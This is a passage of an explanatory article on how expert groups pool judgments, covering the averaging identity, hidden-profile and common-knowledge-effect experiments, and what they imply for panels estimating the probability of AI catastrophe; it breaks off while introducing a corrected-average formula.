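# Hidden profiles, group polarization and groupthink in expert deliberation

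## Why a group is compared with the average of its members

Group deliberation is discussion among the members of a group before they give a joint judgment or revise their individual ones. Juries, company boards, intelligence agencies and scientific panels rely on it, assuming that people who exchange facts and reasons end up nearer the truth. Psychologists have tested that assumption since at least the 1930s and found that discussion often helps, but that a group sometimes does worse after talking than the plain average of what its members thought beforehand. Hidden profiles, group polarization and groupthink are the best-known explanations of how that can happen.

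Suppose a government asks a panel of experts for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next five years. It can collect each expert's private estimate before any discussion and combine the estimates by a fixed rule, or it can let the experts talk first and take the number they arrive at. Surveys of AI researchers use the first method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites one example, the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, whose median respondent expected high-level machine intelligence by 2047.

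Many panels combine averaging with some exchange of views. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took 272 experts through three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings with reasons, see what their peers wrote, and may then revise. The final mean estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5% by 2030, where "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The IDEA protocol, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts, adds direct discussion. The experts estimate alone, discuss their disagreements, and estimate again before someone aggregates the numbers.

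Did the exchange make such a number any better? To answer that, one needs something to compare it with.

### The arithmetic of averaging

The usual comparison is with the average of the private estimates, because the group could have had that number without talking. Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Group Judgments*, a long law review article on how groups pool what they know, calls it a "useful benchmark". It is also a harder one than it looks. Researchers often report that groups beat their average member, and a group can do that and still lose to the average of its members. The gap between the two standards comes from an identity that holds for any set of numbers:

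*squared error of the mean = mean squared individual error − variance of the estimates*

Each member's error is the difference between their estimate and the group mean plus the difference between the mean and the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged over the members, the cross terms cancel because differences from a mean add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the average squared difference between the estimates and the mean, plus the squared error of the mean.

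If three experts privately estimate 10, 20 and 60 when the true value is 24, their mean of 30 is off by 6 and has a squared error of 36. Their individual errors are 14, 4 and 36, and the squares of those errors (196, 16 and 1,296) average 502.7. The variance of their estimates, or average squared distance from 30, is 466.7. Subtracting the variance from the experts' average squared error gives the squared error of the mean (502.7 − 466.7 = 36).

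The squared error of a group's mean estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Since a variance cannot be negative, the mean never has a larger squared error than the members have on average, and it has a smaller one whenever any two members disagree. This holds even if the members are not expert, independent or honest. Scott Page, the social scientist usually associated with the identity, illustrates it in lecture slides with guesses at the weight of an ox, which Francis Galton collected at an English livestock fair and analysed in 1907. The mean squared error of the individual guesses was 2,956.0 and their variance was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the mean was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, and the mean by less than one.

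Some members can still be closer to the truth than the mean, as the expert who said 20 was in the example above, and the identity allows most of them to be. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, checked almost 10,000 sets of economic forecasts by professionals and found that the mean beat every individual in under 2% of the sets and most individuals in under 70%. More disagreement doesn't necessarily improve the average either, because individual error grows along with the variance. If the 60 in the example were a 90, the variance would nearly triple, but the squared error of the mean would rise from 36 to 256. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection to Page's use of the identity. In the economic forecasts, too, a wider spread went with a larger error in the mean.

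The identity holds both before and after a discussion, so the change in individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance, as Pilgrim and Becker (2024) show in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*. Communication usually reduces variance, which fell in 90% of the 2,236 trials that they re-analysed from six earlier papers. Members can therefore become more accurate while their average gets worse. Say the three experts talk and come out at 28, 32 and 36. Their mean is now 32, and its squared error has risen from 36 to 64, but the average of their individual squared errors has dropped from 502.7 to 74.7. The meeting improved the experts' own beliefs, but a government that wanted a single good estimate would have done better to average their answers without it.

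"The average" also depends on the rule. If four experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, the mean is 14.25% and the median is 7.5%. The expert at 40% makes the mean nearly twice the median. A third method, popular among forecasters, converts the probabilities to odds, takes their geometric mean, and converts the result back to a probability, which gives about 8.6%. The choice partly follows from how one scores errors. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, derived decompositions of the same type for measures other than squared error. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds takes the place that the mean has under squared error. Whether discussion beat "the average" in a study can therefore depend on which average the study used.

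Sometimes neither the median nor the mean of a group's estimates is accurate. Sunstein asked colleagues on the University of Chicago law faculty to estimate the weight of the fuel that powers a space shuttle, which is four million pounds. The median answer was 200,000 pounds, and a single extremely high guess raised the mean to 55,790,555 pounds.

### What talk can add and what it can spoil

Averaging takes the members' estimates as they are, but a discussion can change the information and interpretations they are based on. One expert may know of a test result that the others have never seen, and another may have misread the question as being about human extinction when the panel meant a million deaths. Sunstein's 2004 working-paper version of the article also describes a more ambitious hope, that discussion produces an answer none of the members had beforehand.

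Averaging helps most when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth, so that the errors partly cancel. *Learning While Deciding in Groups* (Tindale and Winget, 2017), a review of research on group decisions, explains that Richard Larrick and Jack Soll call this "bracketing". Discussion can make members less independent and less candid. If they have all moved towards one persuasive colleague's estimate before averaging, the average reflects that colleague's error.

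Social psychologists distinguish two reasons why people in a group change their view or keep it to themselves. Under informational influence, they treat what others say as evidence about the truth. Under normative influence, they want to fit in or fear disapproval, and their private view may stay the same.

Informational influence can mislead a group of sensible people, as Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt showed in an experiment that Sunstein describes. An urn held either two red balls and one white (urn A) or two white and one red (urn B). Subjects took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it was, with $2 for a correct answer. In one round the urn was B, but the first two subjects drew red and said A. The next four drew white but also said A. The third subject's reasoning was sound, since two apparent reds outweigh one white, but the announcements after that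 added no new information. The six draws together favoured B by odds of four to one. If each subject had voted secretly on their own draw, the majority would have chosen the right urn.

Normative influence depends more on who is in the group than informational influence does. People with low status in a group speak less and have less influence, which Sunstein attributes partly to the penalties they would face for dissenting. The anonymity of a Delphi panel partly removes that pressure, but it does little to reduce informational influence, because the experts still see one another's numbers.

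How much harm either does depends on the task. An intellective task, such as a sum or a logic puzzle, has a right answer that whoever finds it can demonstrate. A judgmental task has no agreed way to show that an answer is right. The distinction comes from Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis, and Tindale and Winget use it to explain why groups behave so differently across experiments. On an intellective task, one member with the solution, or sometimes two, can win over a majority that started out wrong. On a judgmental task, the side with the most initial support tends to win, so the group improves on its members when most of them lean the right way and does worse when most lean the wrong way. Forecasting is a judgmental task. *Group deliberation*, a textbook chapter on the subject, notes that if someone gives a candidate a 30% chance and the candidate wins, the result alone cannot show whether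 the forecast was right.

Most of the named failures of discussion are particular ways these influences do damage. In a hidden profile, the members' facts together favour one option, but the facts each member holds alone favour another. Groups often miss the better option, partly because of the common knowledge effect, by which a fact weighs more in the group's judgment the more members knew it beforehand. Group polarization is the shift of a group, after discussion, to a more extreme position in the direction its members already leaned. For example, a mildly worried panel may become very worried. The term does not mean two camps moving apart. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's theory that cohesive, insulated groups under pressure put agreement ahead of critical appraisal. Janis drew it from foreign-policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion.

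Pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not, can arise without any meeting. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence" describes how this mistake could grow, as people who think they are in the minority keep quiet and make their view seem even rarer.

### Sunstein's case for averages and markets

Sunstein draws on these failures to argue that institutions rely too much on discussion. They could instead average private judgments or use an information market, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as the forecast.

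For averages, he cites an experiment in which 56 students guessed the number of beans in a jar. Their mean guess was 871, the true number was 850, and only one student did better than the mean. He also cites more relevant evidence from thirty comparisons in forecasting, in which the average of several experts had 12.5% less error than the individual experts did. For discussion, his working paper cites an experiment that Robert Thorndike published in 1938, in which some 1,200 people answered true-or-false questions alone and then in groups of four to six. When most of a group had started out right, the group went with the majority 79% of the time. When most had started out wrong, it still did so 56% of the time. Whether the majority was right therefore had some effect on the group's answer, but less than which side had the majority. The groups got 66% of the answers correct, against 62% for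 individuals.

Markets perform best in Sunstein's account. In the week before four US presidential elections, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets missed the vote shares by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup polls. A small market inside Hewlett-Packard predicted sales more accurately than the official forecast in six of eight cases. Sunstein's explanation is that a committee member who speaks up bears the social penalty alone and shares the benefit with everyone, while a trader with good information keeps the profit. Most traders need not be wise, since about 85% of those on the Iowa market were passive and the active remainder set the prices.

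The case is strong on incentives but weaker on how representative its examples are. Reia and Fontanari suspect that the ox and the bean jar are famous in large part because of selective attention, and their results for professional forecasters are consistent with that. Tindale and Winget add that hidden profiles are not typical of the decisions most groups face, that following the majority usually serves groups well, and that Delphi panels do at least as well as groups that meet face to face. Sunstein grants that averages also fail when members share a bias or know almost nothing. He wants to repair discussion rather than abolish it, for instance by having members write down their views anonymously before anyone speaks.

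### Why catastrophe estimates are a hard case

Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is an almost purely judgmental task. No expert can prove to the others that 5% is right and 20% is wrong, so little stops the group's number from following the majority or the most confident speaker. Feedback will not settle the matter soon. A five-year forecast of a million deaths will resolve, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether 21.5% was a good estimate. Saeri and colleagues present their figures as a summary of what experts believe and don't claim that they match real frequencies. Human extinction is harder still, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened. Markets have the same problem, since a contract on extinction can never pay the people who bet on it.

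Suppose the four estimates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 40% are scored by squared error, counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The squared error of their mean, 14.25%, is 0.023 lower than the experts' average squared error whether or not the catastrophe happens, because the identity makes the gain equal to the variance of the estimates. A government can therefore know in advance that averaging will do better, on average, than picking one of its experts at random. It can learn only from the outcome whether a discussion would have beaten the average.

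Evidence on this question has to come largely from elsewhere. In laboratory experiments, the researcher knows the truth and controls who holds which fact, but the groups are often strangers who spend an hour on an invented problem. Formal models show what ideal reasoners would do with the same information, and therefore which shifts of opinion count as errors. Historical cases have real experts and real stakes, but the historian already knows how things turned out. Surveys can compare what experts believe with what they think their colleagues believe, but can't show who is right. Forecasting panels on AI come closest to the question, but so far only their short-run forecasts can be scored. Researchers have recently begun to run discussions among language models, where they can repeat the same meeting thousands of times, but the results may not carry over to people.

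## Experiments on choices: facts that only one member knows

The case for discussion is strongest when group members know different things. If one engineer knows that a valve sticks and another knows that it has no backup, a short conversation could reveal a risk that the average of their two estimates may miss. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus built an experiment around this situation, and most later work on hidden profiles follows their design.

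### Seven facts for A and four for B

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) starts with an imaginary group of three people who must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing, so anyone who knew them all would choose A. Each person's preference before the group meets depends on which facts that person knows.

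If everyone knows all eleven facts, they all prefer A and the meeting only reassures them. They also all prefer A if each knows three facts for A and two for B. If each knows five of the facts for A and all four for B, they lean only slightly towards A, and exchanging the remaining facts can make them surer of it, which is roughly how persuasive arguments theory accounts for group polarization. The hidden profile is the remaining case:

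| | Person X | Person Y | Person Z | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for A | a1, a2, a3 | a1, a4, a5 | a1, a6, a7 | 7 |
| Facts for B | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 4 |

Each person now knows four facts for B and three for A, so each prefers B. All three would vote for B, and averaging their private ratings would also put B ahead. Discussion could still lead them to A, the better option, because each person knows two facts for A that the others don't, while everyone already knows all the facts for B.

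No method that only combines private judgments can pass this test. A group that talks and still chooses B has done no worse than a vote would have, but it has missed the gain that would have justified meeting.

### The student-president experiment

Stasser and Titus tested the idea on 228 psychology students, who read about three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 characteristics, such as a grade average or a position on dormitory visiting hours. Other students had rated these characteristics beforehand. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. Candidates B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

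The students studied their sheets, privately named a favourite, handed the sheets back and wrote down what they remembered. They then met in groups of four to agree on a candidate. The experimenters had warned them that other members of their group might have information they lacked.

In 18 groups, every member read all the information. In another 21, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. The four members' sheets together still contained everything. Stasser and Titus designed this condition to produce a consensus for B. In a further condition, the sheets steered two members towards B and two towards C, on the theory that disagreement would bring out more facts.

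When all the facts were shared, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. When the facts were split, 18% of 38 groups did. The planned argument did not help, since 12% of those groups chose A, against 24% of the groups with a planned consensus, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the consensus condition, the share of students who privately preferred A fell from 25% before the discussion to 20% after it, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. The fall for A amounts to about four students, which is weak evidence that talking did harm but much better evidence that it did not help.

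The candidate with the most supporters at the start, or tied for the most, won in 52 of the 56 groups. Seven of the groups with split facts chose A, but all seven included at least two members who had liked A from the beginning. When the students repeated the memory test after the meeting, those with split facts remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had known all along, but no more of the bad points, which their colleagues could have told them.

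### Why shared facts come up more often

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose every member mentions any given fact they know with probability *p*, independently of the others. A fact that only one member knows comes up with probability *p*. A fact that all *n* members know stays out of the discussion only if every one of them fails to mention it, so it comes up with probability

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

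If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know (*p* = 0.3), a shared fact has a 76% chance of coming up in a group of four (1 − 0.7⁴), and an unshared fact has a 30% chance. In a group of ten, the chance rises to 97% for a shared fact but stays at 30% for an unshared one.

The same formula applied to the eleven facts in the table shows how a group can go wrong without anyone being biased. With three members and *p* = 0.3, each shared fact comes up with probability 0.66. On average the discussion then contains 2.6 of the four facts for B and 2.5 of the seven facts for A (0.66 from the shared fact and 1.8 from the six unshared ones). It slightly favours B, although the evidence strongly favours A. The discussion favours A on average only when each person mentions more than about 38% of what they know.

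Stasser and Titus thought that preferences make matters worse, because people more easily remember facts that support their preferred option and feel that they ought to argue for it. Reputation may also matter. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, members rate one another as more capable for mentioning facts that everyone already knows. People whom the group already regards as experts or leaders need that approval less and raise unshared facts more often.

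The simple formula also leaves out time. Once a group has mentioned most of its shared facts, the remaining facts are mainly unshared, so new facts should come up late in a long discussion. In a review of the field, *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) conclude that groups that agree quickly stop before they reach the unshared facts.

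### What the pooled studies found

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42 after correction for measurement error. The correlation was 0.50 when "sharing" meant bringing out facts that only one member had, and 0.32 when it meant talking openly in general. Groups also spent far more time on facts that everybody already knew. Sharing was related to performance outside hidden profiles too, though somewhat less strongly.

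Lu, Yuan and McLeod reached a similar result in 2012 from 65 hidden-profile studies, as Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. The proportion of its unshared facts that a group mentioned correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, while the proportion of the discussion spent on those facts correlated at only 0.25. Mentioning a fact at all seems to matter more than dwelling on it. These are correlations, though, and a group with abler or more interested members might both share more and decide better.

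Another analysis, of 45 results from 20 publications, also found that groups discuss more shared than unshared information, but the difference was smaller than expected. It was smaller when groups had few options to choose from. It was also smaller when they had less than half an hour, which is surprising if long discussions help. Finally, it was smaller in hidden profiles, which groups are known for failing, than in tasks where the options were equally good. This suggests that a shortage of exchanged facts does not fully explain those failures.

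### Bargaining over preferences

Another possibility is that groups don't use their meetings to exchange facts. Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie had groups make 36 similar decisions in an average of 56 minutes, and concluded that the members combined their opinions and paid little attention to anything else. This is not surprising, since the groups spent only about a minute and a half on each decision. But Hastie and other colleagues had also found that about a third of the juries they studied voted early and repeatedly, while another third went through the evidence before settling on a verdict. If a group with a hidden profile starts by comparing preferences, it will find that everyone agrees and see no reason to continue.

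The way a task is presented can encourage this. In 1992, Stasser and Dennis Stewart gave groups a murder mystery. They told some groups that the clues were sufficient to solve it, and told others to judge which suspect was most likely. The groups with "solve" instructions paid more attention to unshared clues and found the culprit more often. Brodbeck and colleagues count the "judge" instruction among the things that push groups into negotiating. Nobody could honestly give a panel on AI catastrophe the "solve" instruction, because its evidence is not enough to settle the answer.

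Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested the effect of preferences more directly. Participants worked alone on a choice between job candidates. Each read part of the information, then everything that the other members of an invented group had received. Before reading this second part, some also learned which candidates the other members supposedly preferred. Nicholson and colleagues report that 28% of the participants who learned the preferences found the best candidate, against 61% of those who did not. Knowing the preferences made participants less likely to choose the best candidate even when one of the invented members favoured that candidate.

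The participants had all received the same facts, so a failure to exchange information can't explain the gap. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who knew their colleagues' preferences paid less attention to the facts that followed. Jarrett (2010), in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, quotes Mojzisch as saying that 90% of group discussions begin with members sharing their initial preferences.

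### Holding on to a first choice

Even when working alone, a person who has formed a view from part of the evidence may judge the rest by whether it fits that view. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt named this the individual preference effect in 2003. One reason for it is that people examine a fact more closely when it contradicts what they believe, and so find more wrong with it.

Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, tested whether the effect requires a group. In their first experiment, students chose among three applicants for a professorship, then read a transcript of an invented discussion that included every fact. The full set of facts favoured A. Some students had initially received facts that favoured C, while the other people in the transcript kept confirming facts that favoured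 B. After reading the transcript, 58% of these students still chose C, 23% chose A and 19% chose B.

Their second experiment removed the transcript and used three plain lists of facts. Students who read one list, named a favourite and then read the other two chose the best candidate 25% of the time. Students who received all three lists together, and named no favourite until the end, chose it 78% of the time. Both sets of students had the same facts with the same repetitions, and differed mainly in whether they committed early. However, only the students who committed early had a list labelled "your information", and people tend to trust their own information more. Students who read everything on a single list without repetitions chose the best candidate 87% of the time. Only one of 15 real groups that met to discuss their separate lists chose the best candidate.

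Faulmüller and colleagues then calculated how often groups would have chosen the best candidate if the individual preference effect had been their only problem. If every fact comes out, each of three members still has only a 25% chance of recognising the best candidate, and one member who sees the answer can always convince the others, the group succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. The other 42% of groups would fail even under these conditions. If the group follows its majority instead, the success rate drops to 16%, which is not significantly different from the 7% that the real groups achieved.

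The 25% is only four students out of 16, so the calculation is sensitive to small changes. If six had succeeded, the 58% would have become 76%. The gap between 25% and 78% is still large enough to take seriously, and it implies that making people share more facts may not prevent a wrong choice when members have already made up their minds.

### Errors that nobody can correct

The economists John Lightle and John Kagel and the psychologist Hal Arkes suspected a simpler cause, because participants in most of these experiments have to hand back their sheets before they talk. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, they repeated the student-president task with money. Each member earned a dollar for every good characteristic of the chosen candidate and lost 50 cents for every bad one, so finding the best candidate took only addition and subtraction.

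When groups could bring their notes to the meeting, all 12 found the best candidate, compared with 2 of 18 without notes. Students remembered about a third of what they had read. In a model where members share everything they remember, they would need to remember at least 58% to have an even chance of finding the best candidate. The rounds with notes always came last, so practice may have helped a little, but it is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

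Lightle and colleagues then cut the characteristics from 16 per candidate to seven. Students now remembered 85% of their facts correctly, and the model predicted that 78% of groups would succeed, but only 35% did. Since 93% of groups chose the candidate who came out best on the checklist they had filled in together, they were not bargaining over preferences.

Many of the checklists were wrong, however, because students had misremembered about 13% of their facts, for example by writing down a bad point as a good one. When the fact was shared, someone else usually remembered it correctly, and groups corrected 124 of 141 such errors. When only one member had known the fact, nobody could correct it. Shared facts favour the worse candidate in a hidden profile, so correcting mistakes favours the worse candidate too. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded 67% of the time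 if they could have corrected errors about unshared facts at the same rate. The need to correct errors would also help explain why groups spend so long on facts they all know, since those are the facts on which they can notice that their memories disagree.

Discussion also clearly beat voting in this experiment. Only 5% of the students' private choices were for the best candidate, compared with 35% of the groups' choices. A vote would nearly always have picked the wrong candidate, though the groups still did much worse than their members' combined knowledge allowed.

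Unlike the 12 out of 12 in the paid experiment, the students in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment mostly chose wrong, even though they read every list at their own pace. This is probably because the two experiments used different kinds of facts. In the paid experiment, each rating had a fixed monetary value. Students choosing a professor had to decide for themselves how much it matters that a candidate is helpful or dislikes interruptions, and a first impression can influence that decision. An expert panel can always use notes to avoid forgetting facts, but it rarely has a fixed scale that leaves little to interpret.

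### What helps

Real disagreement helps groups make better decisions. Stasser and Titus had tried without success to create it by handing out conflicting facts. Their students did not always form the preferences that the information sheets were meant to produce. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues instead asked students for their preferences and grouped them accordingly. Each of the 135 groups of three had to hire an airline pilot from four candidates. Three of the candidates were equally attractive wrong answers, so the members of a group could disagree without any of them being right.

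When all three members began with the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups chose the best one. When they disagreed but nobody favoured the best candidate, 26% did. When one of the dissenters favoured the best candidate, 62% did, and when every member had all the information, every group did. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three favoured different candidates. Groups with dissent talked for 26 minutes on average, against 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the available facts, against 54%. In one unanimous group, the members named their favourites, saw that they agreed and stopped without mentioning any facts.

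The 26% is the most informative of these figures, because no one in those groups pointed the others to the answer. The 62% partly reflects the presence of an advocate who happened to be right, and in practice nobody knows beforehand which dissenter is right.

Pretended disagreement has a weaker record. In devil's advocacy, a member or subgroup attacks a proposal regardless of what they believe. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that it led to better decisions than free discussion but also to more personal conflict, which might make a decision harder to carry out. They say the benefit may shrink when the profile is more strongly hidden. Greitemeyer and colleagues assigned each member of a three-person group one candidate to argue for. According to Nicholson and colleagues, the groups brought out more unshared facts, but their decisions were no better.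 If people discount facts that contradict their own view, hearing more such facts from someone playing a part would probably change little.

Groups also do better when everyone is told who knows about what. Stasser, Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum found in 1995 that such groups discussed more unshared information and solved more hidden profiles. Members can ask the right colleague, and they have a reason to believe a fact that nobody else can confirm. Brodbeck and colleagues warn that experts tend to stray outside their own area, where they mostly repeat what everyone knows, and that groups have no strong norm against this.

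The easiest remedy is to discuss the facts before the preferences. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt had 60 groups of three students meet face to face to choose a job candidate. The best candidate was found by 7% of the groups that began by exchanging preferences and 40% of those told to exchange information first. Most groups still failed, as one would expect if members had already settled on a favourite in private.

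That advice partly conflicts with the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates first. This order keeps the estimates independent, but experts may become attached to their first number. A possible compromise is to circulate the evidence, collect private estimates after everyone has read it, and hide them until the group has discussed the facts. The experiments on hidden profiles involved choices rather than probabilities, so they support this compromise only indirectly.

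To help catch mistakes, members can also bring their notes, and an organiser can have two people look into each important matter. In a hiring task, Nicholson and colleagues had groups imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and explain why, and found that this improved both the exchange of information and the decision. According to their review of earlier attempts, simply changing a group's size or making it answerable to outsiders has improved neither.

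Many of these experiments, including those on first choices, dissent and the order of discussion, come from one circle of German psychologists who often gave students similar tasks. The evidence for the basic failure is much broader. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, a review that draws mainly on that circle's own work, argue that a remedy has to make people both discuss and think about the information more intensively and with less bias. That would explain why procedures that only increase the number of facts mentioned often disappoint.

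### Professionals do it too

Students choosing imaginary candidates have little expertise and little at stake. James Larson and colleagues ran the best-known studies of professionals, in which teams of physicians had to diagnose hypothetical patients. In their 1996 study, the members of each team watched different versions of a video of a patient interview, so that some symptoms were known to the whole team and others to only one member. The team then met to discuss the case.

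Symptoms that everyone had seen came up earlier and more often than those only one physician knew about. The senior physician, who led each team, repeated more of the case information than the others did, and repeated unshared information at an increasing rate as the discussion went on. Training evidently did not remove the bias toward shared information, but a leader who kept returning to the neglected facts could work against it. This fits the idea that people with an established reputation can mention things nobody else recognises without losing credibility.

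Results from other professions are similar. Brodbeck and colleagues reviewed hidden-profile experiments on business, hiring, medical and criminal cases, with participants from students to senior practitioners. Groups without special help mostly solved between 0% and 30% of the cases. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch similarly found that teams in general share more information when their members resemble one another and could have answered correctly alone. Mixed teams of specialists, who have the most to gain from sharing, tend to share less.

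### What a planted answer can and cannot show

Researchers can judge that a group failed only if they have first decided which answer is right. Stasser and Titus acknowledge in a footnote that by the "best" candidate they mean only the one whom most of the group's combined information supports. Even that standard is not entirely firm, since a third of the students who read all the facts about all three candidates privately preferred someone other than A before any discussion. They may have weighed dormitory policy differently from the students who rated the items.

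The researcher also chooses how to distribute the facts, and a hidden profile is the arrangement in which a biased discussion does the most damage, which Stasser and Titus describe as the worst possible case. With the other three arrangements of the eleven facts, a group that discussed only what everybody knew would still choose A. The harm hidden profiles do in practice depends on how often real groups face them. Tindale and Winget point out that they are untypical, but nobody has measured their frequency. A panel that missed four out of five hidden profiles, but faced one in only every fifty questions, would make errors because of them less than 2% of the time.

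Hidden profiles are probably more common in some groups than in others. The members of a jury hear the same evidence, so little of it is unshared. A panel on AI risk may include people from competing companies, each of whom has seen internal test results that the others haven't. Such a panel would have more to gain from discussion than a jury, and more to lose if it discussed only published work. But its members might also have reasons to keep quiet, such as a confidentiality agreement or an employer's interests. Participants in the experiments nearly always share a goal and can say whatever they know. When they fail, it is usually not because someone wanted to hide information, and the remedies have mostly been tested on people who were willing to cooperate.

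Nearly all these groups also received some assurance that a best option existed, and groups in the later experiments often knew they could win a prize for finding it. A forecasting panel has no such assurance, and it produces a probability rather than a choice. It can therefore give a colleague's unfamiliar fact a little weight, for example by moving from 5% to 8%, whereas a group that must pick one of three candidates either uses the decisive facts or doesn't. Researchers need groups that produce numbers to measure how much weight such a fact receives.

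## Experiments on numbers: the common knowledge effect

Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, had groups of three read short descriptions of students in an introductory psychology course. Members privately estimated each student's grade, then agreed on a group estimate. A given fact about a student could go to one, two or all three members, so the researchers could compare how much it influenced the group's estimate depending on how many members knew it before the meeting.

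A fact influenced the group's estimate more when more members had known it before the discussion. As with choices, this may be because a fact comes up more often when more people can mention it. Another possible reason is that a fact everyone knows has already shaped all three members' private estimates before anyone speaks, while a fact one person knows has shaped only one. To separate these explanations, Gigone and Hastie held the private estimates constant in their analysis, and the number of members who had known a fact then made no detectable difference. The facts seem to have affected the group's estimate only through the members' private estimates, not through the discussion.

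The groups were also no more accurate than the average of their members' private estimates, although the three members together had more facts than any one of them. Sunstein concludes that they would have lost no accuracy by averaging those estimates instead. The members were unaware of any of this. An expert who reports a finding and sees the panel's number rise a little would probably also think the panel had taken the finding into account.

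The political scientist Daniel Myers suggests in a working paper, *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation* (2009), that some members may instead have withheld information on purpose. If some wanted generous grades and others strict ones, a generous member who alone knew of a student's poor attendance might have kept quiet about it. Gigone and Hastie did not record what their members wanted, so they can't rule this out, but it seems a minor worry when students are grading strangers.

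### How a fact loses two-thirds of its weight

A simple model reproduces all three results. Suppose every member starts from the same base number *a* and adds a fixed number of points, *w*, for each fact they hold. A member who does not hold a fact adds nothing for it. If the group has *N* members and reports the mean of their estimates, a fact that *n* of them hold enters *n* of the *N* sums, so

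*group estimate = a + the sum, over all facts, of (n/N) × w*

The group's number is the mean of its members' private estimates, so a fact that everyone holds gets its full weight, and a fact that one member of three holds gets a third of that weight. Once the private estimates are known, who held which fact has no further effect, and the group is exactly as accurate as the average of those estimates.

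Suppose three experts would each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% on the published evidence, but one of them has also seen an unpublished test result that should add 9 points. Their private estimates are then 14%, 5% and 5%, and the panel reports the average, 8%. If all three had seen the result and weighted it properly, they would have reported 14%. The panel's estimate rose by 3 points instead of 9, the same as if the experts had averaged their private estimates without meeting.

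So discussion of this kind harms the estimate no more than averaging would, but it doesn't remove the main weakness of averaging. It may still make people trust the number more. Sunstein describes an experiment on choosing political candidates in which members were significantly more confident after discussions that had focused on shared facts.

The loss is larger in a bigger group if the number of people who know the fact stays the same. If only one expert in ten had the same test result, the mean would move from 5% to only 5.9%. If the proportion stays the same, adding people makes no difference. A crowd in which a third have seen the result averages 8% whether it has 3 members or 3,000. *Neutral Pivoting*, a 2024 paper on forecasting by crowds, makes the same point about shared information in general, that the bias it causes does not diminish as the crowd grows.

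### Points and odds

The model is linear, so a fact adds the same number of points whatever else a member believes. This is a reasonable approximation for grades in the middle of the scale, but it works badly for probabilities. Raising 5% to 14% multiplies the odds by about 3.1, from 1:19 to roughly 1:6. If the test result is evidence of that strength, it would move an expert from 40% to 67%, a rise of 27 points rather than 9.

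The *n/N* rule still holds if facts add and estimates are averaged on the log-odds scale. The test result then gets a third of its proper effect on that scale, and the panel of three ends up at 7.1% instead of 8%. The choice of scale matters more when the panel misses several facts at once. Suppose a second expert holds a different finding of the same strength. The private estimates are then 14%, 14% and 5%, with a mean of 11%. Combining the two findings would give 23% if their percentage-point effects are added, and about 33% if the odds are multiplied. No kind of average can reach either figure, because an average always lies within the range of the estimates.

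Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, proved a related result without assuming that facts add up in this way. When forecasters use their own information accurately, the arithmetic mean gives shared information its proper weight and private information too little. This makes the combined forecast underconfident, especially when the forecasters know very different things.

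The model also assumes that members make no guesses about facts they haven't been given. But real facts often go together, so someone who has heard that a student enjoys the course may already have guessed that the student attends. Learning about the attendance should then change that person's estimate less than it would for someone who knew nothing. In that case the group loses less than the formula implies.

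### Correcting the average without a meeting

If averaging gives unshared facts too little weight, one could try to correct the average instead of holding a discussion. Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, do this by also asking people to predict what their peers will say. *Neutral Pivoting* offers an especially simple version:

*corrected estimate = 3 × average estimate − 2 × average prediction of the others' estimates*

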